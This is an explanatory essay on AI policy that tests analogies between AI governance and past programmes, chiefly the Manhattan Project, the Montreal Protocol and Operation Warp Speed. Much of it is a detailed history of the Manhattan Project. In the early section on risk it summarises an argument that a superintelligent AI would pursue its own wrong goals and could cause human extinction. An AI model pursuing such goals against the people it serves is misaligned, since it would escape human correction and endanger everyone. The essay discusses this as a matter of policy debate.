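# Comparing AI with the Manhattan Project, the Montreal Protocol, Operation Warp Speed and other past programmes

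## What comparisons with past programmes are used for, and how to test one

People debating what governments should do about artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with past government efforts. Three common examples are the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb by 1945; the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which states phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer; and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped COVID-19 vaccines into use. In each case governments attempted something large and mostly succeeded.

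People use these comparisons to argue for quite different things. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites that passage as an example of growing government interest in controlling the technology. Samuel Hammond had already made the same comparison to promote safety rather than a race to AGI. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), he called for a crash programme, a publicly directed effort to reach one technical goal fast, accepting some waste.

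Others use comparisons to argue for limits or a halt. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) calls for a worldwide agreement on how capable AI systems may become. As evidence that such agreements can hold, Fauchet points out that many states have nuclear weapons but none has used one in war since 1945. Advocates of a treaty to stop the most powerful systems also cite the Montreal Protocol. People cite nuclear history in support of a race, a safety programme and a ban, which is a reason to doubt that it settles much by itself.

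### The risk argument and why its holders are in a hurry

Much of the haste comes from a claim about superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in practically every intellectual task. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the claim in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. They see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. In the board game Go, for example, programs went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one. They argue that a system far ahead of people in everything would very probably pursue goals of its own, and that these would very probably be the wrong ones, because developers do not know how to give a system the goals they want. Making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend is called alignment,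 and it remains an unsolved problem. If a superintelligent system had the wrong goals, Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction, which would leave no one to correct the mistake.

The urgency comes from both the stakes and the expected timing. In 2025, they did not rule out AI more capable than any human arriving within a year or two, and said they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Treaties and agencies usually take more than a year or two to set up. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, therefore wants an immediate ban "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

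Even those who fear the disaster can only guess how likely it is. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has called a 10 percent chance within 20 years a reasonable number, but in April 2024 he said he thought the risk was more than half. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, reports the objection that no hard scientific evidence exists for a catastrophic risk from AI, and adds that AI has had no Hiroshima to demonstrate one. Alignment is the central issue, because someone who expects developers to solve it in the ordinary course of their work has little reason to support a crash programme on safety and even less to support a ban, though that person may still want to win a race.

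### Four jobs for one precedent

People may cite a past programme for any of four purposes: to show that something is possible, to convey urgency, to supply a template for an institution, or to give a warning. These purposes require different degrees of similarity, and much of the disagreement about these comparisons comes from critics objecting to a comparison made for one purpose on grounds that apply only to another.

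A comparison used as a template needs the most similarity between the two cases. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check what states do with nuclear material, was a precedent for regulating AI. Uranium is a physical substance that inspectors can weigh and lock up, whereas a trained AI model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. This difference seriously weakens the IAEA as a template, but it doesn't affect the smaller claim that hostile powers can agree on an international inspectorate, because they founded the IAEA in 1957, during a tense phase of the Cold War.

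A proof of possibility can fail in a different way, because the past case may not be an instance of what is now proposed. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue like Fauchet that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. This is true up to a point. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, notes that only ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons although dozens could have, and that President Kennedy had feared as many as 25 by the 1970s. The nuclear case shows that states can refrain from using a weapon and can slow its spread, but it does not show that they can agree never to build one, as a ban on superintelligence would require.

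A smaller but better example of halting research before harm occurs comes from genetics. In the early 1970s, biologists who had learned to join DNA from different organisms worried that modified microbes might spread and cause cancer, so they voluntarily suspended certain experiments. Academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause. In 1975, about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could continue. Vermeer counts this as a success and contrasts it with a failure. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the first babies from gene-edited embryos, in breach of his country's regulations and after scientists had publicly called for a moratorium. Researchers can therefore halt their own work, but the 1970s pause was short, they always intended to resume, and a single scientist later broke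 a similar restraint.

Comparisons that convey urgency don't include a plan. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which many senior researchers signed, ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Readers can learn from it how seriously the signers take the danger, but not whether to race, regulate or stop. Such a comparison is useful only if the new threat is as large as the old one. *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, describes a case where it was not. After an outbreak at a US military base, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people were vaccinated before the end of the year. No pandemic came, and public health officials lost credibility.

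Of the four uses, warnings support the widest range of conclusions. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for why physicists kept building something they knew could wipe out humanity. He found reasons very like those AI developers give now, and concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will almost certainly build it. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same physicists, that scientists have considerable influence over what happens and therefore a responsibility to use it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that the comparison itself is misdirecting AI policy.

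### What scholars do with the nuclear analogy

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works to see what authors draw from nuclear history. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include Cold War strategy. She left out works that hardly engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing treaties to particular military uses of AI.

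Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address. The first is how societies initially handle a transformative technology, which some works study by going back to the years around the discovery of fission in 1938. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that rivals would stay close behind any leader in AI, so nobody should count on a lull at the end for safety work. The second is strategy between rival powers. Hatz reports a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. The third is international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is often used as a model and often criticised. The fourth and newest is safety regulation within one country, where authors borrow from the rules for nuclear power, such as the principle that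 an operator must demonstrate in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold.

Critics usually object that AI is too different from nuclear technology, because it is a general-purpose technology used across the whole economy and private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that the main uses of the analogy do not need close similarity. Writers borrow terms for strategic rivalry from the nuclear age, such as deterrence. They also draw lessons about what will not work, which can come from the differences between the two technologies. And they find encouragement to discuss bold ideas, because governments in the 1940s seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body.

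She is clearly right about warnings. The point about bold ideas is weaker than it looks, because that plan failed. It shows that serious people can propose such a thing, which a reader may easily mistake for evidence that it can work. Her selection rules also favour the analogy somewhat, since a work had to draw lessons and make recommendations to be included. The review is therefore good evidence of how authors use nuclear history, but it doesn't show that their lessons are sound. Hatz also relays two cautions from the literature, that there has been only one nuclear age to learn from and that nobody can rerun it with one thing changed.

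### Which technology is AI like?

A proposal to copy a past programme usually rests on an unstated view of what AI is. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them by whether they concern what AI is (a brain, a black box), how it works (an autonomous agent), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (a weapon, a judge) or its side effects (a pollutant). Each analogy draws policymakers towards some issues and away from others. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons leads them to think about state rivalry and proliferation, while comparing it to electricity leads them to think about industry and who shares in the gains. Someone who proposes an IAEA for AI has already half-assumed that AI resembles fissile material, and one could say the same of vaccines when the model is Operation Warp Speed, or of ozone-destroying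 chemicals when it is the Montreal Protocol.

Maas does not claim that such framing decides everything. He cites a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" leaned more towards social remedies, though a majority of them still chose policing. He advises against looking for the correct metaphor and suggests asking of each one which features it emphasises, which it hides, and what follows for regulation if the hidden ones matter.

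Vermeer is more willing to say when a model fits. He compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as models for AI, and finds none a perfect match. The best guide depends on the kind of AI.

| Technology | Security or safety risks | High barriers to developing it | Physical assets to control | Kind of AI for which its governance may suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Serious, broad risks; costly to acquire and use; physical parts that inspectors can monitor |
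| Internet | No | Falling over time | Yes | Minimal risks |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes | Easy to obtain, possibly very dangerous |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No | Vermeer advises caution in using this model at all |

But one AI system can belong in two rows. Training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips and the power to run them, and several proposals in Hatz's review would control chips much as governments control uranium. Once a developer releases the model for download, the nearest precedent is encryption, where the US government tried and failed to stop the spread of freely available software. A policy copied from the nuclear case might work until the model is released, but hardly at all afterwards.

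### How to reason from a past case

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught a well-known course on such difficulties at Harvard, and in 1986 turned it into a book, *Thinking in Time*. According to Harvard Kennedy School, they started from the premise that officials automatically turn to past cases they remember, usually drawing on limited knowledge of history. They hoped to make officials aware of this habit and slow it down.

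In *A Framework for Foresight*, Donato (2024) explains the procedure. Before anyone discusses what to do, the staff write down what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they presume. When somebody offers an analogy, the staff list the similarities and differences between then and now. May's rule of thumb was to keep talking until they had at least three of each. They also trace the issue's history on a timeline, put odds on the outcomes they expect, and ask what new evidence would change their minds. A checklist on a NASA history page has much the same steps, with the added advice to ask "What is the story?" instead of "What is the problem?"

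The comparison of AI with nuclear technology easily passes May's test. Vermeer notes that both have civilian and military uses, both demand great expertise and resources, and some people see both as a danger to humanity as a whole. The differences are that commercial uses have driven AI while military uses drove nuclear technology, that AI's end products are digital, and that companies now hold the position governments held in the 1940s. Listing likenesses and differences keeps people from overlooking a difference, but it doesn't settle the argument, because which difference invalidates the comparison depends on what the comparison is used for.

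Donato's example of the method done well is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which predates the method. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and the moral similarity helped persuade Kennedy against the strike. They also considered parallels with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, but dropped them. Donato concedes that crediting the outcome to good use of history would be simplistic.

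Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used interviews and declassified documents to examine how American leaders decided to intervene in Vietnam. He found that leaders use analogies to process information and reach decisions, as well as to justify policies they have already chosen. Analogies with the Korean War, the concessions to Hitler at Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu can account for the choices made in 1965. Khong uses cognitive psychology to explain why leaders often reason badly with analogies. People tend to pick a case that comes easily to mind and looks similar on the surface, then fit new information to it. If the same is true of AI policy, a comparison with the Manhattan Project made for effect in a speech may shape what officials do long afterwards.

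Analogies also persuade the public. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* found in experiments that Americans had more confidence in a leader's foreign policy decision when the leader backed it with a historical analogy. The extra confidence came from hearing the analogy rather than checking it. Analogies did better than appeals to gut feeling, but no better than other rational justifications, such as appeals to experts.

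### Six questions for any past programme

Six questions reveal the most important differences when someone proposes repeating a past programme for AI. The comparison has to hold on all six if the programme is used as a template, but may need to hold on only one or two if it is cited just to show that something is possible.

- Was the goal defined and measurable? A bomb explodes or it does not, and a trial can show whether a vaccine protects people. For AGI even the definition is in dispute, as the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) acknowledges near its start.
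- Was the science known? Money and urgency speed up engineering more reliably than they produce discoveries. Physicists knew of fission before the Manhattan Project began; nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence.
- Who owned the means? In 1946 Congress put all fissionable material in the hands of a public commission. Private companies train the most capable AI models and hold the results.
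- Which powers did the government use? A wartime state can commandeer what a peacetime one has to buy, and a treaty binds only the states that join it.
- Who lost by success? Vaccine makers stood to gain from Operation Warp Speed, whereas the ozone treaty took a product away from its manufacturers. A ban on superintelligence would forbid leading AI companies the thing they are trying to build.
- How did it end? A programme can reach its goal and still disappoint those who expected a lasting advantage from it. Some American policymakers believed after 1945 that their monopoly on the bomb would last indefinitely, Vermeer writes, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

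## The Manhattan Project: organisation, money and wartime powers

The US Army put one officer in charge of the whole Manhattan Project in September 1942, and the project delivered its first bombs within three years. People who call for another Manhattan Project usually have those three years in mind. For about three years before that, American officials had known that a bomb might be possible and had done little about it. Gosling (2010) finds in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history for the US Department of Energy, that the project grew out of a series of small commitments rather than a single decision.

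### From a letter to an Army command

German chemists discovered in December 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split in two, a process called fission. If each split released neutrons that split other nuclei, the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt to explain this and to warn that Germany was probably supporting such research. Roosevelt was not briefed on the letter until October. He then set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, a government scientist. The committee's first expenditure was $6,000 in February 1940.

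In June 1940, with France about to fall, the science administrator Vannevar Bush persuaded Roosevelt in less than ten minutes to create a National Defense Research Committee, which took over uranium research and had its own money. A year later Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development by executive order, and Bush, as its director, reported directly to the president. But Bush still lacked evidence that uranium would matter in the war. He asked the National Academy of Sciences for two reviews in the first half of 1941, and neither gave him reason to expect a weapon in time.

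The evidence came from a British group called the MAUD Committee. In July 1941 it reported that about ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that the bomb could be ready in about two years. The Americans had been thinking about chain reactions with slow neutrons, in which the metal would blow itself apart before much of it had split. The British had worked out that fast neutrons would solve this.

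Historians disagree about what happened next. Gosling writes that Bush and his deputy James Conant went to work on the report immediately. Ord (2022) writes that Briggs filed it away without showing it to his scientists, in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, a study meant to inform work on new technologies such as AI. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. Ord also lists Bush among those who held the American effort back. In any case, Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, but to go no further without permission.

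The British expected a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year to cost $20 million, but Ord calculates that the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. Roosevelt would probably have found an accurate figure harder to approve in peacetime.

By the time Roosevelt gave his written approval, in January 1942, the United States was at war. Bush had already reorganised the work. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that he also set up a Planning Board to handle engineering, procurement and plant construction. The plants were so large that the project needed the Army Corps of Engineers, which could also keep the work secret. On 13 August 1942 the Army established the Manhattan Engineer District, with headquarters in New York. Its first head, Colonel James Marshall, was cautious and put off buying a good site in Tennessee. On 17 September the Army put Leslie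 Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Within two days he had moved to buy the site and obtained higher priority for scarce materials.

On 1 December 1942, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building plutonium plants, without waiting for proof that a self-sustaining chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first one the next day. Roosevelt approved full-scale construction on 28 December.

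### Why the project built several routes at once

The hard part was obtaining the explosive. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so chemists cannot separate the two. Physical methods can, but they have to rely on a difference in mass of little more than 1 percent. In 1942 the project had three candidates. The electromagnetic method sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more. Gaseous diffusion pushed uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass slightly more easily. The centrifuge method spun the gas so that the lighter molecules concentrated near the centre. The project could also avoid separating uranium by making plutonium, a different element that also undergoes fission. Uranium-238 turns into plutonium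 after absorbing neutrons in a nuclear reactor, and chemists can then extract the plutonium.

On 23 May 1942 the scientific leaders recommended pushing all four methods towards production, because they could not tell which would prove best. According to Gosling, the project by that spring had plenty of money but too little time, the reverse of its early problem. Groves likewise told the Chicago scientists that a wrong decision was better than none, and that they should pursue more than one design if no single one stood out.

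In November the project's leaders dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and decided to build full-scale plants for the other three methods without building pilot plants first. This haste caused problems at the electromagnetic plant, where rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted the magnet coils, and Groves had to shut down the first production unit in December 1943. Workers were building the enormous gaseous diffusion plant before anyone could make a satisfactory barrier for it.

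In the summer of 1944 none of the routes looked certain to work. The project turned to liquid thermal diffusion, which separates uranium isotopes between a hot wall and a cold one. The Uranium Committee had dismissed the method in 1940, but Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, had kept developing it. It couldn't enrich uranium enough for a bomb, but it could supply slightly enriched material to the other plants. Abelson's own plant had 100 columns, and Groves gave a contractor 90 days to bring one with 2,142 into use. By early 1945 the project was running its separation methods in sequence.

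The designers also needed more than one kind of bomb. For uranium-235, they could fire one piece of the metal into another down a gun barrel. They abandoned a similar gun design for plutonium in July 1944 because an impurity in reactor-made plutonium would set off the reaction too early. The alternative was implosion, an untried method that used shaped explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory, reorganised it around the problem, and his team tested an implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. American aircraft dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August.

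Ord thinks the close finish partly reflects good management, since Groves could move money to whichever bomb was falling behind. Funding every method was still wasteful. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs. The centrifuge, which the project abandoned, turned out after the war to be about 50 times as efficient as the other separation methods. But nobody could have known this in 1942, and the war set a deadline, so it was reasonable to pay for several methods in case some failed. The approach also depended on having several methods that could work according to sound theory. A crash programme in a less mature field may not have them.

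### Sites, contractors and money

Groves divided the work between three main sites and left much of the construction and operation to industry. Ord calculated the shares of cost from official accounts.

| Site or expense | Work | Who did it | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating uranium-235; a trial plutonium reactor | Stone & Webster, Tennessee Eastman, Union Carbide, DuPont and others | 60% |
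| Hanford, Washington | Producing plutonium | DuPont | 20% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and assembling the bombs | Civilian scientists under Oppenheimer, on an Army post | 4% |
| Other research and development | Mainly physics and chemistry | University laboratories | 4% |
| Everything else | Special materials, heavy water, bombers and crews, administration | Various | 12% |

DuPont's managers at first resisted the job. They told Groves that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible but unlikely. The company was also still suffering from accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War. It agreed to work for its costs plus one dollar, hand all patents to the government and stay out of the bomb business after the war. Its experience proved valuable in September 1944, when the first Hanford reactor started up but shut down within two days because xenon, a by-product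 of fission, was absorbing the neutrons. DuPont had built extra fuel tubes into the reactor, which some scientists had criticised as too cautious. Using those tubes gave the operators enough power to overcome the xenon.

Gosling puts total spending by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion. Ord's total, which adds up monthly figures to August 1945 and includes the cost of adapting bombers, is $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 money. Spending peaked in 1944 at around 0.4 percent of US GDP. Although the programme was a large industrial project, it cost only about as much as nine days of the war. Two thirds of the money went on construction.

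At its peak in June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, almost one in a thousand Americans. Conditions were bad and many left, so around 500,000 people worked on it at some time. Scientists were a small fraction, perhaps 6,000 to 10,000. They cost little, but Ord thinks they were the one resource that money couldn't quickly increase. America had a good supply partly because Hitler had driven many out of Europe.

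### The powers behind the speed

Besides money, Groves relied on emergency powers to clear a valley of its residents and get copper ahead of others. Such powers let a government go beyond its normal authority in a war or crisis to commandeer, prioritise, spend or waive rules. The First War Powers Act, which Congress passed in December 1941, let the president reorganise government agencies and authorise departments to sign contracts without the usual rules. The Second War Powers Act of 27 March 1942 allowed the Secretary of War to obtain any real property by purchase, gift, transfer or condemnation (compulsory purchase through a court). *Basic Data on Land Acquisition, Hanford Engineer Works* (1943), an Army document, cites the second act as the authority for taking the Hanford site.

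Early in 1943 the Army told the residents of Hanford and the neighbouring settlements to leave. The National Park Service's *About Hanford* reports that about 1,500 people were given 30 to 90 days' notice, while the Nuclear Museum reports about 2,300 people and a minimum notice of 28 days. The Army told owners only that it needed their land for a war project. It also barred Native American tribes from land they had always used. By mid-July the core of the site was empty, according to the Department of Energy, and the Army brought in prisoners from a federal penitentiary to harvest the remaining crops.

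The War Department's *Hanford Engineer Works* memorandum on the roughly 2,000 tracts at Hanford shows that the Army had bought 683 directly and gone to court for about 1,200, and that the owners of 226 of these had received only part of their money. Owners who thought the offers too low could sue, and the National Park Service reports that courts often doubled the compensation. But owners could not keep the land. In *United States v. 165.1978 Acres of Land*, a case about property for the Navy, a federal court held that judges had no say in whether such a taking was desirable. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Army officer in charge at Hanford often settled rather than fight over the price, because time mattered more to the project than money.

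Groves depended on priority ratings to get materials. These ratings legally required suppliers to fill some orders before others, and the War Production Board, which managed the wartime economy, controlled them. In a 1965 interview held by the Nuclear Museum, Conant called getting the top rating, AAA, one of the project's turning points. According to Book Summaries' condensed version of Groves's memoir, Groves got it by threatening to recommend that the government abandon the project if the board refused. Ord gives the rating granted in September 1942 as AA-1, a grade lower. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives presidents a similar power today.

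Even with a high priority rating, the project ran short of some materials and equipment. The magnets at Oak Ridge would have needed so much copper that the Army instead borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the coils. Shortages of electronic tubes and generators threatened the schedule throughout 1943.

Congress had passed the war powers openly, but most of its members did not know what they were paying for. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how the administration kept the project secret from them. Roosevelt paid for the early research from discretionary funds. Bush advised him that defending the request before an appropriations committee "would be ruinous to the essential secrecy". Officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions, among them Senator Harry Truman. One representative threatened to raise the matter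 on the House floor, then relented. Eventually the administration told a small group of politicians about the project so that they would approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet.

The cost estimates grew with little outside scrutiny. In November 1941 a scientific committee thought that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. In December 1942 Bush guessed at $400 million for the bomb, by Wellerstein's reading of his letter to Roosevelt. The project eventually cost about five times that. Gosling calls secrecy a blessing in disguise because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, and Wellerstein objects to it for the same reason. Both attribute the project's speed to this freedom. A government that wants to repeat this in peacetime would have to decide whether it is willing to withhold information from its own legislature.

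### What secrecy kept, and from whom

Secrecy began with the physicists. In 1939 and 1940 Szilard pressed his colleagues to stop publishing. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published evidence that a chain reaction was possible, but Fermi agreed to withhold his finding that graphite works well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and ruled it out, which left them dependent on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord counts Fermi's silence as a probable success for secrecy, but he has some doubt because Soviet scientists had published the correct figure for graphite and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

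Secrecy failed badly against the Soviet Union. John Cairncross, a British civil servant, passed on a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, so Soviet scientists may have seen the British results slightly before American scientists did. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, handed over a detailed description of the implosion bomb. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, and the physicist Theodore Hall independently gave away parts of the same secret. By one Soviet estimate, spies passed on a total of 10,000 typed pages. Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

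Attempts to keep secrets sometimes revealed them. In 1940 Soviet physicists inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known names had disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the government published Smyth's official account, partly to make clear what scientists could and couldn't discuss. The censors had meant to leave out a sentence about fission products poisoning reactors, but it appeared in the first version and they deleted it from the second. Soviet readers later compared the two texts line by line and learned from the deletion that the poisoning mattered.

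Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was that a bomb could be built. Before 1945, any government starting a programme risked spending a fortune on nothing. Hiroshima showed everyone that a bomb was possible, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its effort. No security system could have kept that secret once the United States used the weapon.

### How the scientists treated the danger

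In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would create temperatures never before reached on Earth, which might start nuclear fusion in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea. The reaction might then spread around the planet. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. The physicists redid the calculations and convinced themselves, Teller included, that a runaway reaction could not happen. It had seemed possible only because Teller's assumptions were very pessimistic.

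AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* reports the only recorded limit on acceptable risk. In 1959 the novelist Pearl S. Buck wrote that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, flatly denied this in 1976, saying that ignition was impossible and probabilities were irrelevant. AI Impacts believes Buck because Compton lived three more years and never corrected her. That is weak evidence for a number people now quote as if it had been official policy.

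Ord gives the physicists credit for checking, but doubts that they did it well enough. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and people who badly wanted the bomb were judging whether it was safe. He points to Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test that exploded with three times the predicted force because the Los Alamos scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. They made this mistake even though they had spent longer on that calculation and knew more by then. Ord would have had a second team work through the ignition problem independently and another group argue the strongest case against going ahead.

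Castle Bravo does show that excellent physicists miss things, but the Manhattan Project's physicists did not need to predict an exact yield to rule out igniting the atmosphere, and they could start from a theory they understood. AI researchers, as AI Impacts notes, have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction from AI, and their estimates range from about 1 percent to near certainty. The Manhattan Project shows that scientists can stop to check a catastrophic possibility during a race, but it offers little guidance on what to do when the check gives no clear answer.

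The physicists had much less influence over what happened to the bomb. In October 1941 Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a handful of senior officials, and Bush told the scientists to leave such questions alone. Ord considers this a serious mistake because several scientists were thinking harder about the consequences than the politicians.

Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. Germany had decided in 1942 not to try to build one during the war, but the Allies learned this only towards the end of the war. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British mission, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 when he heard that the Germans had given up. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why, so his departure was unlikely to start a debate, and the work continued.

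By the spring of 1945, with Germany beaten and Japan the target, scientists at the Chicago laboratory began to organise. A committee chaired by James Franck, with Szilard among its members, argued in June that dropping the bomb on Japan without first demonstrating it in an uninhabited place would start an arms race. The committee thought only international control of atomic power could prevent one.

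The government did consider a demonstration. The Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use, had discussed the idea over lunch on 31 May and turned it down. Its members feared that the bomb might not go off, that the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move prisoners of war into the area, and that a failure would waste the shock of a new weapon. Four leading physicists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, then reconsidered the question and found no technical demonstration likely to end the war. The Interim Committee agreed with them on 21 June. The Franck Report therefore did not change the decision on Japan. It had also called for international control, which the United States later proposed to the United Nations in the Baruch Plan of 1946.

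Szilard tried again on 17 July 1945, the day after the desert test, when he and 69 others on the project signed a petition to Truman, who had become president in April. They asked him to weigh the danger of an arms race and not to use the bomb unless Japan first knew the full surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. The petition never reached him. According to Ord, its main effect was to encourage Groves to act against Szilard and dismiss many of the signatories.

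The government listened to the scientists on physics, where they had expertise and authority, but overruled or ignored them on policy. They had no vote on policy and no public audience, and they could not appeal to newspapers or Congress without breaking the law. By the time most of them objected, they had also finished the work the government needed from them.

### Lessons about lead times, and the case against the model

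Ord treats the bomb as a partial guide to AI, comparing it to another traveller's account of a journey through a nearby land. He notes that the world is not in a total war, that AI is not simply a weapon, and that companies may compete where governments once did. He bases his warning against leaving safety work to the end of an AI race on an estimate of how long a front-runner can keep its lead. He estimates that even with the security of Los Alamos, key ideas would probably reach rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough.

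His evidence that ideas leak is stronger than his evidence that rivals then catch up quickly. Soviet scientists learned of the plutonium route in 1943 and had a detailed design for the implosion bomb by October 1945, but they still had to find uranium and build reactors, and they tested their first bomb only in 1949. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, did not test one until 1952. Stolen ideas save a rival much less time when it also needs scarce industrial plant. In AI, the time saved would depend on the rival's access to chips and power. But a thief who copied a finished AI model would have the product itself, whereas atomic spies could not carry away a finished bomb.

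Ord concedes that Soviet spies had unusual advantages, above all communism's appeal to educated people in the 1930s. He still expects spying to remain effective, and suggests that a belief in open technology could similarly motivate leaks.

He is more cautious about whether secrecy makes a race worse. In 1943 American physicists knew so little about the German programme that they feared an attack with radioactive poisons, and some began theoretical work on such weapons. Better information would have calmed them then, but before 1942 it would probably have sped the Americans up. Germany might also have expanded its own programme had it known how far the Americans had got. Information about a rival tends to speed up a race when the rival is close and slow it when the rival is far behind.

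Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks people should stop using the project as a general model for applied science. In 2013 he listed calls for a Manhattan Project for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. Most seemed to mean only a big government investment. He argues that the real project was over budget and largely unaccountable, and that its purpose shifted while hardly anyone was allowed to discuss it. It began as a deterrent against a German bomb and ended with the destruction of two Japanese cities. Because so few people had considered what should come afterwards, the United States finished the war without a coherent atomic policy. Congress almost immediately rejected the administration's plan for controlling the technology at home, and the expensive plants declined.

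He also objects that the project was mostly engineering and construction, as the 4 percent spent on Los Alamos suggests. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar develops this point in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*. By about the summer of 1942, he writes, physicists had worked out the essentials of the theory, and the project had a clear goal that they understood well. He contrasts it with an initiative to map the human brain, which aims to discover things nobody yet knows. He thinks brain research is better compared to the small-scale nuclear physics of the 1930s, which would have been hard to run as a secret military programme.

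This is true of most of the money but somewhat oversimplifies the science. In the summer of 1942 nobody had yet produced a chain reaction, and implosion still required new research under great pressure in 1944. The project could make discoveries along the way, provided they were steps towards something already known to be possible in theory.

Wellerstein allows one exception, writing that another Manhattan Project might be justified against an existential threat comparable to the feared Nazi atomic bomb. People who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction will say that AI qualifies. They would still have to explain how they would avoid the other problems he describes, including a legislature that did not know what it was funding and a weapon whose target changed after the original threat had gone.

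## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

Gibbons reports that in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The White House later likened its AI programme, the Genesis Mission, to the wartime project. Some people who speak of a "Manhattan Project" for AI want the United States to build AI that outperforms humans before China does, while others want a government programme to find out how to make such AI safe. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse has set out the safeguards that would be needed if the government centralised the work, without taking a side on whether it should.

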